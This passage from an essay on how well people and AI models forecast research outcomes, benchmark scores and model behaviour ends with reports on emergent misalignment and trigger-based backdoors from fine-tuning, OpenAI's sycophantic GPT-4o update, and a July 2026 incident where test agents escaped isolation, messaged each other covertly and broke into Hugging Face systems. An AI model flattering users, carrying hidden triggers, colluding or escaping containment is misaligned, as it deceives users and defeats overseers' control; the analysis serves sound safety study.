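Wen and colleagues also give a higher figure of 60.0%, which counts only the best-performing person on each topic. They describe it as a ceiling on human performance, but it is weak evidence of skill because they picked the best person by their scores on the same pairs. If five people guessed at random on nine pairs each, the best of the five would get nearly 70% right on average. The experts also didn't agree with each other much. Individual answers matched the group's majority 75.1% of the time, compared with about 69% for five people tossing coins.

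The test was hard because it included only ideas good enough to appear in a paper, either as new methods or as existing ones worth comparing against. Researchers may be quite good at rejecting bad ideas before anyone writes them up, but this test could not measure that skill. Professional football scouts look unskilled for the same reason when they are compared only with each other. Wen and colleagues describe the 45 pairs as challenging, and the AI system they built for the task scored 64.4% on them, compared with 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs.

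That system is also the best evidence on why the experts did badly. Wen and colleagues started with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that scored about as well as chance, and trained it further on 6,000 older pairs with known results. They tested it on pairs that included at least one idea published after the model's training data ended, and checked that it was not simply favouring newer ideas, longer descriptions or famous laboratories. Since the model learned to get 77% right, the descriptions must contain valid cues. Researchers seldom get this kind of practice, because they read many papers but rarely write down a guess before looking at the results, let alone thousands of times. Some of what the model learned may concern which comparisons authors choose to publish, which would be less useful for choosing experiments. On 35 unpublished ideas its accuracy was 63.6%, which is still above chance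 but based on a small sample.

### Why people did better on yes-or-no questions

A later study seems to contradict the result for the experts. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a large set of questions from scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. For 100 events in AI, they compared people with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and gave both the same packets of evidence from before the event. The yes-or-no questions asked whether a specific advance would happen by a given date. Some described what did happen, and others described an altered version that did not. People answered 73.0% of these questions correctly, and the model answered 52.5% correctly. When asked which of four technical approaches had led to the advance, people were right 67.0% of the time and the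 model 40.0%.

The two results are compatible, mainly because the questions are different. A researcher may know that results on some test have improved every few months and that another improvement is likely this year, without knowing which of two new methods will produce it. Such general knowledge is of little help with Wen and colleagues' pairs, since both ideas in a pair address the same problem, often at about the same time.

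The people in the two studies also had different information. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study had short descriptions of the ideas and their own memory. Those in the 2026 study had evidence that someone had already collected for the question, and collecting evidence is much of the work of answering a question.

Part of the gap may also come from hindsight, because the events in the 2026 study had already happened when people answered. Wu and colleagues told them to skip any question if they recognised the paper or result behind it, but someone who follows AI may know roughly how a line of work turned out without remembering a particular paper. Wu and colleagues accept that they could not completely remove this advantage. The 73% is therefore better evidence about judging specific claims with good material to hand than about forecasting. Answering "no" to every yes-or-no question in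 the complete set would have been right 57% of the time, which is another reason for caution.

### Predicting how much an idea will help

Choosing the better of two ideas is a crude test, because a researcher with a limited number of chips also needs to know how much better it is. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five recent AI models could predict the size of the difference. The study used eight past Kaggle competitions, where entrants build models for tasks such as identifying dog breeds or predicting taxi fares. For each competition, the researchers started from a middling solution and had models propose changes to it, half meant to raise the score and half meant to lower it while still looking reasonable. They then carried out the changes, which gave them measured results for 269 ideas to compare with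 each model's predictions.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an R² of 0.49, meaning that a straight-line fit to its predictions accounted for 49% of the variation in the results. It correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas. It did better when Bansal and colleagues left out the ideas that barely changed the score, for which the direction may be mostly luck.

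This looks much better than the results of Wen and colleagues' experts, but the comparison is unfair because about half of the changes were meant to do harm, and it is easier to spot a harmful change than to rank two published ideas. The models also saw the code for each change. Bansal and colleagues tested no people, so nobody knows how an experienced researcher would have scored. The tasks were small, with runs limited to 15 minutes, and each idea ran only once, so noise may explain some of the misses.

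Some of the prediction errors are probably not noise. In the dog breed task, a model suggested making the classifier's starting point much simpler, a change meant to lower the score. Opus 5.5 predicted a drop of 1.29 standard deviations, measured against the typical spread of results on that task, but the score rose by 1.00.

Bansal and colleagues say that all five models systematically underestimated large changes. When the actual change was 2 standard deviations, the best model typically predicted only about 1.2. This does not mean the forecasts were too timid, because a forecaster with only weak cues should predict something close to the average. Whether forecasts are too timid or too bold depends on the average result that follows a given prediction. Bansal and colleagues' figures for Opus 5.5 imply that when it predicted a change of 1 standard deviation, the actual change averaged about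 0.8, so its forecasts were slightly too bold. The same calculation gives lower figures, between 0.6 and 0.75, for the other four models.

*Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explaining why an idea should work makes forecasts of its effect more accurate. AI models forecast the effects of planned changes in 336 experimental situations, with or without a written explanation of why the change should work. The explanations did not produce a confirmed gain in accuracy. In the part of the study on the toxicity of molecules, they reduced the difference between a model's repeated forecasts by 64.5%, but the average error barely changed. Forecasts did improve when the researchers supplied a mechanism they knew to be right. A merely plausible explanation seems to make forecasts more consistent, which is easy to mistake for accuracy. The study tested models, not people,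 but the result fits Kahneman and Klein's account of confidence, in which a judge feels sure because the story is coherent.

### Skill at iterating

Researchers usually work in the loop that Owen's interviewees described, in which each result shapes the next experiment, rather than making a single prediction and waiting to see whether it comes true. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well people and AI models work in this loop. It tested the parts of research taste that remain once somebody else has chosen the problem, which are choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from results.

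Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Oxford, and at least two of them attempted each of the eight tasks. In a published sample task, the researcher must select training text in nine languages from a large, messy pool so that a small language model trained on it ends with the lowest possible loss. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on a single chip and 120 hours overall. The expert described experiments in words, and an AI agent wrote the code, ran it and reported back. AI models attempted the same tasks with the same agent doing the coding, so differences in programming skill should have mattered little.

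Jaffe and Sherburn's main measure is a compute multiplier, which is the compute an expert needs to reach a certain score divided by the compute a model needs to reach it. If the expert needs 20 chip-hours and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. Two attempts rarely end on the same score, so the comparison uses the lower of the two final scores. For example, if the expert finishes with the lower score after 40 chip-hours, and the model reached that score after 20, the multiplier is also 2. Jaffe and Sherburn then average the multipliers over several attempts and all the tasks.

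Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a wide 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The model's figure is an average over its attempts, while the expert baseline for each task was the best human attempt, so a typical expert would have done worse than the baseline. Opus 5.5's advantage was more in reaching good results faster than in reaching better ones. On a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1, it finished at 1.14.

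How the experts spent their 40 hours is more informative here than who won. In the attempts that set the baseline, they proposed an average of about 49 experiments each, roughly twice as many as the strongest models. They typically changed one thing at a time and stopped experiments that were going badly. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same run, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another of Anthropic's models, rarely repeated a run to check and tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment.

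Checking the variation matters because researchers try many changes. Suppose the score has a standard deviation of 0.01 across identical runs, and a researcher tests twenty changes that do nothing. On average, the best of the twenty will look almost 0.02 better than it is. A researcher who adopted it would be mistaking luck for improvement. Measuring the variation first takes a few runs and lets the researcher catch this mistake. It also follows Tversky and Kahneman's advice to statisticians.

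The experts' habits show why a person can be bad at predicting which idea will work and still be good at research. If one change in ten helps, a researcher who has no idea which ones will should still find about five improvements in 49 experiments. Good guesses would make the search faster, but it works without them as long as each result comes back soon and the researcher can tell a real improvement from noise. Iterating well depends on designing tests that take little time and compute, noticing when a result is too good to be true, and giving up on a bad idea early, none of which Wen and colleagues tested.

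Predictions improve during a search because earlier results serve as cues, but they remain far from perfect. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments after seeing the earlier experiments in the same attempt. The simplest forecast is that the next score will be the same as the last one. Running some experiments nine times showed how much of the variation was unpredictable noise. The best models closed about half of the gap between the simple forecast and the limit set by noise, and the rest could be learned only by running the experiments.

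Jaffe and Sherburn say the main limitation is that they designed the tasks to be easy to check and to give quick feedback. Scoring usually took less than ten minutes, and the score researchers could see was a good guide to the hidden score that counted. Real research often lacks such a signal. To test how much this mattered, they made versions of four tasks in which the model could not see any scores and had only a loose description of what they measured. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts never tried these versions, so it is unclear how much human performance would have fallen.

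The models responded sensibly by making their own tests, but those tests were not always good. Opus 4.5 mostly built them from its own training data, and they often predicted the real score poorly. Researchers who choose their own measure of progress can make the same mistake. They will get quick, clear feedback on that measure, and may become very good at raising a number that has little to do with what they wanted.

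Quick feedback also becomes harder to get as experiments grow. When Khatri and colleagues compared reinforcement learning recipes at larger scale, each run took 16,000 GPU-hours, as much chip time as 400 complete attempts at a TasteVal task. Their whole budget would have covered about 25 such runs. A researcher at that scale can't try 49 things and keep whatever works. They have to drop most ideas based on a hunch or on small runs, which can rank the ideas wrongly. The 45 pairs suggest that a hunch about which of two respectable ideas is better is little more accurate than a coin toss.

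## Forecasting benchmark scores one to four years ahead

Most people outside AI companies want to know whether a model can fix a bug or solve a mathematics problem, not what its loss will be, and they usually look to benchmark scores for the answer. OpenAI's researchers forecast GPT-4's loss very accurately, but a loss forecast doesn't show which tasks a model will be able to do.

### From loss to a task score

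Suppose a task has 30 steps and a single wrong step spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, completes the task with probability 0.9^30, or about 4%. Raising the per-step accuracy modestly, to 97%, raises that probability more than ninefold, to 0.97^30, or about 40%. Two earlier models that got 70% and 80% of the steps right would have scored 0.002% and 0.1%, and anyone who saw only those scores could easily have concluded that the task was hopeless.

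Forecasting errors grow in the same way. A researcher who expects 95% per step when the true figure is 97% will forecast a score of 21% instead of 40%. Researchers don't know the per-step figure in advance and cannot determine it from the overall loss.

Hu and colleagues argue that the average loss hides useful information and that no single formula fits every task. They trained a neural network on the past accuracy and token-by-token losses of published models and used it to predict later accuracy. Across 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves. The network extended a record of scores that had already begun, an advantage that long-range forecasters lack. Researchers can also forecast well when they control the training recipe. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which accuracy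 often followed a simple power law in training compute under controlled conditions. A forecast of the best score in the world four years from now has to allow for recipes that have not yet been invented.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", such as multi-step reasoning, which smaller models lack and which appear suddenly once models pass a certain size. Scores typically stayed at chance level as models grew, then rose well above it. If models really gain abilities this way, nobody can forecast them from smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of measure might be producing the jumps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts their finding that exact-match accuracy jumped while the probability that models gave to the correct tokens rose smoothly.

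*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest version of the effect. An underlying quantity rises smoothly, but the benchmark counts a success only when that quantity passes a threshold, so the score goes from 0 to 1 at that point. The 30-step task is a milder case.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a reply by Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear when the loss falls below a tipping point, even with continuous measures. Others accept that the underlying measure may be smooth but argue that rising past a relevant baseline is still a jump in practice. Lu and colleagues attribute the supposed abilities to memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, still describes the suddenness as contested.

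Schaeffer and colleagues' result has limited use in forecasting. A smooth measure helps forecasters only if they have chosen it beforehand and know what level of it a model needs to solve the task. Du and colleagues' tipping points have the same limitation, because researchers can locate them only after some model has passed them.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) partly gets around this problem for tasks on which small models score zero. It gives the models hints of varying strength and fits one formula for accuracy as a function of compute and hint level. Setting the hint level to zero then predicts how accurate larger models will be without hints. The formula fits the known results closely, but the method needs an existing family of similar models in increasing sizes.

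### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, paid for a contest to forecast the best score any system would reach on each of four benchmarks by the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two tested language models. MATH, which his own group had released, contains competition problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. The other two tested video recognition and the recognition of images altered to fool the system. The contest drew 60 to 70 people on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy.

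The best MATH score at the start was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The forecasters came much closer on video (73.0% forecast, 75.3% achieved) and slightly overestimated progress on altered images (70.4% forecast, 66.6% achieved).

Their longer forecasts for MATH were also too low. They had expected 21% in 2023 and 52% in 2025, but the best score had already reached 69.6% by June 2023. When Steinhardt first saw the 2025 forecast, he was surprised by how high it was.

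Steinhardt also paid a team with a good track record about $2,500 to forecast MATH separately, and it gave only about a one in four chance that the best score would exceed 50% even by 2026. Two possible explanations for the errors in the Hypermind forecasts did not apply to this team. These were the small prizes, which averaged about $20 per person per question, and the limits on how wide a range people could enter.

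In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, with his reasons, and scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result, 86.4%, was at the 66th, so neither surprised him much. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters, who answered a month later than Steinhardt, still missed badly on MMLU. At one point their median was 72.5%, even though Steinhardt had calculated that combining two published methods would already give 74.2%.

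His reasoning was less accurate than his numbers. He had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data, and that a new model can be worse than the old one in some respects. He later attributed the largest single part of the gain on MATH, about 8 points, to researchers training the model on its own correct, neatly laid out solutions, which they did only to tidy the format.

### The 2016 survey of researchers

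A 2016 survey asked machine learning researchers how many years it would be until AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. In February 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, judged that AI had achieved 10 of the tasks, compared with about 9 implied by the median answers.

It also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything sooner by the same factor.

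These figures are good evidence that the researchers had the overall pace right, but much weaker evidence that they knew which tasks would come first. They expected AI to achieve 9 of the 32 tasks, and giving every task the same 28% chance would have scored 0.22, almost as good as their own forecasts. Under the scoring rule, six of the ten tasks that AI achieved, including writing Python code and transcribing speech, counted as 10% forecasts. AI had not achieved four of the seven tasks that counted as 50% forecasts, including folding laundry and beating the best players at StarCraft.

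The scoring rule was a little harsh because Rethink Priorities mostly rounded forecasts down to the nearest of the three probabilities. Rethink Priorities also found that shuffling the forecasts among the tasks worsened the score to 0.31, which it took as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would progress fastest. But it shuffled them only once, and shuffling assigns confident forecasts to the wrong tasks, a problem the flat 28% forecast avoids.

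The researchers' answers also depended on the wording. The median researcher said AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty song in ten years, but when asked for the chance that AI could do it within ten years, the median answer was 27.5%. Forecast dates also moved a lot between surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports 2019 forecasts from 296 researchers, which put the even-chance date for an AI-written bestseller at 2034. The comparable date from 2016 was 2059. New language models may have justified the change, but a forecast that moves 25 years in about three probably had little evidence behind it.

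A reader scoring the same 2016 forecasts suspected that the forecasts' success was luck. In a similar survey from 2022, the reader found that researchers still estimated AI was about five years away from doing some tasks that ChatGPT could do within months, and at least one that AI could already do.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, ran a survey around the end of 2024 in which 421 people forecast the best scores at the end of 2025. Most said they had worked on or studied AI, though usually for five years or less. Epoch AI reviewed the results:

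| Benchmark | What it tests | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning engineering (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

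Epoch AI judged the forecasts mostly good, apart from a 20-point miss on Cybench. At the time, the OSWorld result stood at 66.3%, and a later correction doubled the miss on that benchmark to nearly 13 points. Still, on the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the forecasters missed by about 10 points on average, whereas a forecast of no change from the opening scores would have missed by about 40. Their accuracy was partly due to OpenAI's o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench Verified score to 71.7% early enough for some forecasters to take it into account.

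The reasons some forecasters gave suggest why they went wrong. On Cybench, some pointed to the difficulty of the tasks but did not extend the existing trend. Others thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores for fear of scrutiny, which is a judgment more about public relations than about AI. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected scores to rise quickly to the benchmark's ceiling. But Epoch AI found that all the models it had ever run on the benchmark had together solved 87% of the problems, so a forecast of 88% required one model to solve more than all of them combined.

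The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry figures, policy researchers and superforecasters, generalists with a proven record on short-run questions. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

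The experts' miss was smaller than it looks because, as a reader pointed out, the relevant set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to about two solved. A model able to solve 20% of such problems would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in six by luck.

The panel next forecast performance on longer software tasks. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The best figure was 1.5 hours when a new survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) notes in *Experts and Superforecasters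 Update Their AI Timelines* that more than seven months of the year remained.

Taken together, the experts' answers to two of the questions also imply a sharp slowdown after 2026. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of 2026 means one doubling about every seven months, but the median expert expected models to reach 8 hours only in 2030, which implies that each doubling after 2026 would take more than two years. The superforecasters' date of 2028 implies a much milder slowdown. Medians from separate questions need not be consistent, and progress may slow, but the experts would need a specific reason to expect such a sudden change right after the year they were asked about.

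A forecaster who follows the field closely had a similar experience. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its author's mid-January predictions for the whole year. By early March, the forecast for METR's 50% version of the measure already looked clearly too low.

### Experts, crowds and trend lines

Forecasters have mostly underestimated benchmark scores. The central forecast was too low on seven of the nine benchmark questions from Steinhardt's first year and the AI Digest survey, though only slightly on three of the seven. It is less clear whether forecasters have improved. The average error on percentage scores fell from about 13.5 points for 2022 to 10 for 2025, but the two groups forecast different benchmarks, and a single MATH result accounts for most of the earlier figure. The forecasts that missed in 2026 did so within weeks or months, on questions asked by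 people who knew about the earlier underestimates.

Domain experts have at most a small advantage. After the first year, Steinhardt assumed from informal conversations that machine learning researchers would have done worse than Hypermind's forecasters. A year later he ranked the AI experts from a 2022 tournament above its superforecasters, and both above Hypermind. He thought the experts may have done better partly because they heard about a breakthrough on MATH in time. That benefit of working in a field comes from getting news early rather than judging it better. Across all the tournament's near-term questions, which covered much more than AI, experts and superforecasters did about equally well.

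The 2025 and 2026 results support the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, not all of whom were technical, usually gave similar answers to its superforecasters. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but neither group was significantly more accurate.

The contests scored only people, so there is only indirect evidence on whether a simple trend line would have beaten all of them. Epoch AI's reading of the Cybench forecasts suggests that some people would have done better by extending the trend. On MATH, however, this method would have been unreliable. There was hardly any trend to extend in 2021, and a straight line drawn in mid-2022 from 6.9% through 50.3% would have reached almost 100% by June 2023, when the true figure was 69.6%. Steinhardt, who had gone through the possible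 sources of improvement one at a time, came much closer.

### What a yearly score teaches

Benchmark results are excellent feedback by the standards of political forecasting, because they are numerical and arrive within a year. But a person who forecasts five benchmarks a year will have only 50 results after a decade, which a weather forecaster gets in under two months. The 50 results are also not independent, because one strong model can raise several scores at once, as o3 did. A forecaster who underestimates such a model will be wrong about all of those scores.

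Benchmarks also become saturated. The best MATH score rose from 7% to 70% in about two years, so a forecaster who had learned how MATH scores behave would soon have had nothing left to forecast. The next benchmark has different tasks, and the forecaster can mainly apply only a sense of the general pace of progress. Weather forecasters can keep using what they learn because they can expect next year's rain to behave much like this year's.

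A question's closing date can greatly affect how accurate its forecasters appear. The 50.3% score on MATH came out on the day Steinhardt's first forecasts closed. If it had come out a day later, the forecasters would have looked far more accurate and learned the wrong lesson about their own skill.

People can disagree about the result even after the forecast date. Soon after the second year of the contest, a paper reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could run code, and readers disagreed about whether that counted, since the human contests behind the benchmark forbid calculators. The RE-Bench result for 2025 came from one model on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thought that newer, untested rivals might have scored higher. Years after the StarCraft matches, Rethink Priorities responded to an objection by changing its verdict on whether AI had beaten the best players.

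Comparisons with people can be just as uncertain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* relies on statistical extrapolation because the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this measures the models against past human performance. The institute accepts that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time and plans a new round with superforecasters.

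A forecaster can also predict a benchmark score accurately and learn little about the ability the benchmark was meant to measure. The median forecast for RE-Bench was only 0.03 below the result. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench tasks are tidy, come with quick feedback and rarely run in parallel, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code. Scoring above the human expert on such tasks does not mean that AI can do real AI research.

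## Predicting how a released model will behave

People who forecast a benchmark score know the tasks and the marking scheme in advance. Users can ask a released model anything, and the company that released it worries less about how many questions it gets right than about whether it will flatter people, deceive them or act without permission. Training loss does not measure these behaviours. Later training raises whatever score the developers have chosen, which may leave out the behaviour that turns out to matter.

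Some of the worst behaviour is also rare. If a model gave a dangerous reply once in every 100,000, a test of 1,000 replies would have about a 1% chance of catching one. But if the model wrote 10 million replies a day, about 100 of them would be dangerous. A researcher could know what the model's typical replies look like without knowing that it ever gives dangerous ones.

### Insecure code and malicious answers

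In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that had security holes. The model then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praise for Nazis and hostile remarks about humans. According to a press report, Kowatek's *Researchers puzzled by AI that praises Nazis after training on insecure code*, it gave malicious answers to about 20% of non-coding questions. Ordinary users would probably see such answers less often, because many of the questions invite them, for instance by asking what the model would do as ruler of the world. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that the developers did not intend.

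*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts comparison experiments in which training on secure code did not cause the effect, and neither did training on insecure code when the examples presented it as educational. The security flaws therefore can't be the whole cause, and the apparent purpose of the answer seems to matter. Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the user's text. Those models gave malicious answers when the trigger was present and behaved normally otherwise, so a developer who didn't know the trigger could have tested them at length without finding anything wrong.

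Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the researchers rated the actual results "highly surprising", particularly the mention of Hitler and the anti-human statements. Asking beforehand was a good precaution, because people who already know a result can easily convince themselves that they expected it.

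The survey measured surprise, though, not forecasting skill. Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident, and researchers are more likely to publish accidental findings when they are surprising. Researchers fine-tune models constantly, usually with unremarkable results, so they could predict nearly all of those results correctly and still miss this one. Measuring their skill would require forecasts for many fine-tuning experiments, including those with unremarkable results.

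### What the later explanation made predictable

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, soon reproduced the effect and proposed a cause. The researchers trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Every set of bad advice made the model misbehave broadly, but good advice on the same subjects did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurdly wrong advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also made another model, o3-mini, misbehave broadly.

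Wang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, some of which people can interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. One of these corresponds to a toxic character in the text the model had learned from. When they strengthened this feature in the original GPT-4o, it gave malicious answers, and when they weakened it in the fine-tuned models, malicious answers became rarer. Learning to play a bad adviser in one subject probably strengthens a general bad character that the model already had available. Training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to undo the effect of the insecure code.

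On this account, the result was surprising partly because researchers classify insecure code as programming and praise of Hitler as politics, while the two may be close together inside the model. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) examines whether the generalisation is surprising at all, given the original model's internal representations. It also cites work arguing that broad misbehaviour is easier to induce than misbehaviour confined to one task, the reverse of what most people would guess.

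A researcher who knew this explanation could have predicted several later results. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that a team at Imperial College London got higher rates of misalignment with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice about extreme sports than with insecure code. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), researchers deliberately made models misaligned to study them, using the same three subjects, and found rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%.

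The strength of the effect is still hard to predict. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight models on thirteen sets of training examples and found that susceptibility varied widely, with no clear relation to model size. Models with similar overall rates also misbehaved in different ways. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since each combination was trained only once. Harmless examples can also produce some misbehaviour. *Position* (2026) reports that training on unusual but innocent preferences led to misaligned answers 5.9% of the time for aesthetics and 4.5% for toilet humour, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study that used malicious code. Rates this low depend heavily on which model judges the answers and where the researchers set the cut-off.

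The explanation has also given researchers a new cue. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic feature sometimes became more active before the model's answers showed any misbehaviour, so a developer could watch for it during training, much as a neonatal nurse watches for signs of infection. But the feature is a cue to only one kind of misbehaviour, and researchers learned of the cue only after stumbling on that misbehaviour. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

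### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's researchers had tested several changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. One change added a reward during training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Staff emphasized somewhat different causes in public. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes one who mentioned unintended effects of the model's standing instructions and another who said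 the company had not handled user feedback with enough nuance.

Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the model behaved:

- Offline tests, which score the model's answers to prepared questions, generally looked good. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.
- In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it.
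- Expert testers, who spend considerable time talking to each new model, did not name sycophancy as a problem. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI launched the model because users had responded well to it. By Sunday, two days after completing the release, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

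The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it measured, among other things, how often users clicked thumbs-up, and the update had trained the model partly on those same clicks. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on that measure. The feedback was quick and clear but misleading, as in the environments Hogarth calls wicked.

### Whether the testers had real skill

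OpenAI later decided that the testers had been "hinting at something important" and that it should have paid more attention. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule them. He has a good case, because testers who have talked to many versions of a model may well recognise that something is wrong before they can say what, as the neonatal nurses did, and the process had no other way to notice a fault that nobody had written a test for.

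However, one success is weak evidence of skill. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If one of them was bad, a tester who felt uneasy about a single update chosen at random would have had a one in five chance of being right. OpenAI's account does not include how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so we can't tell whether their unease distinguished bad updates from good ones. The testers' complaints were also vague. Their remarks about tone might count as a near miss, since flattery is partly a matter of tone, but the word "off" could fit almost any later problem.

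OpenAI could find out fairly easily whether to trust its testers' unease. Before each launch, testers could write down what they expect to go wrong and how likely they think it is that the company will have to withdraw the update. The outcome is usually known soon, and in this case it took only a few days. After twenty or thirty updates, OpenAI would know how reliable the testers' predictions are. It did promise to give testers' opinions more weight, let volunteers try some versions early and add tests for sycophancy, but none of the changes it announced involved tracking how accurate the testers' judgments were.

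### The agents that left their test environment in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the incident in a technical report and in a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

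OpenAI had expected some of this. It isolated the agents because it knew they might try to reach things they shouldn't. It had also studied reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task in a way the designers did not intend, for about a decade. It had built monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It also left out other safeguards that it uses in its products, partly to see the models' full capabilities.

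OpenAI had not expected the agents to organise. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI now thinks the behaviour came from earlier training in which models worked together through an official tool. It found signs of this only when it reviewed its training records after the incident.

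OpenAI also had not meant to set impossible tasks. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked on a hopeless task, the more likely they were to try something that wasn't allowed.

In its technical report, OpenAI called the incident "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", by which it meant impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. This describes the causes fairly, and they resemble those of the GPT-4o episode, in which harmless-looking changes combined badly. But OpenAI's staff had already seen too much for "unexpected" to be accurate. In late May, one team noticed an agent leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. In late June, a security alert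 led staff to the test and to the improvised message board, and they advised that there was no need to stop it. The tests resumed on 7 July, after a service failure that the agents had caused. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

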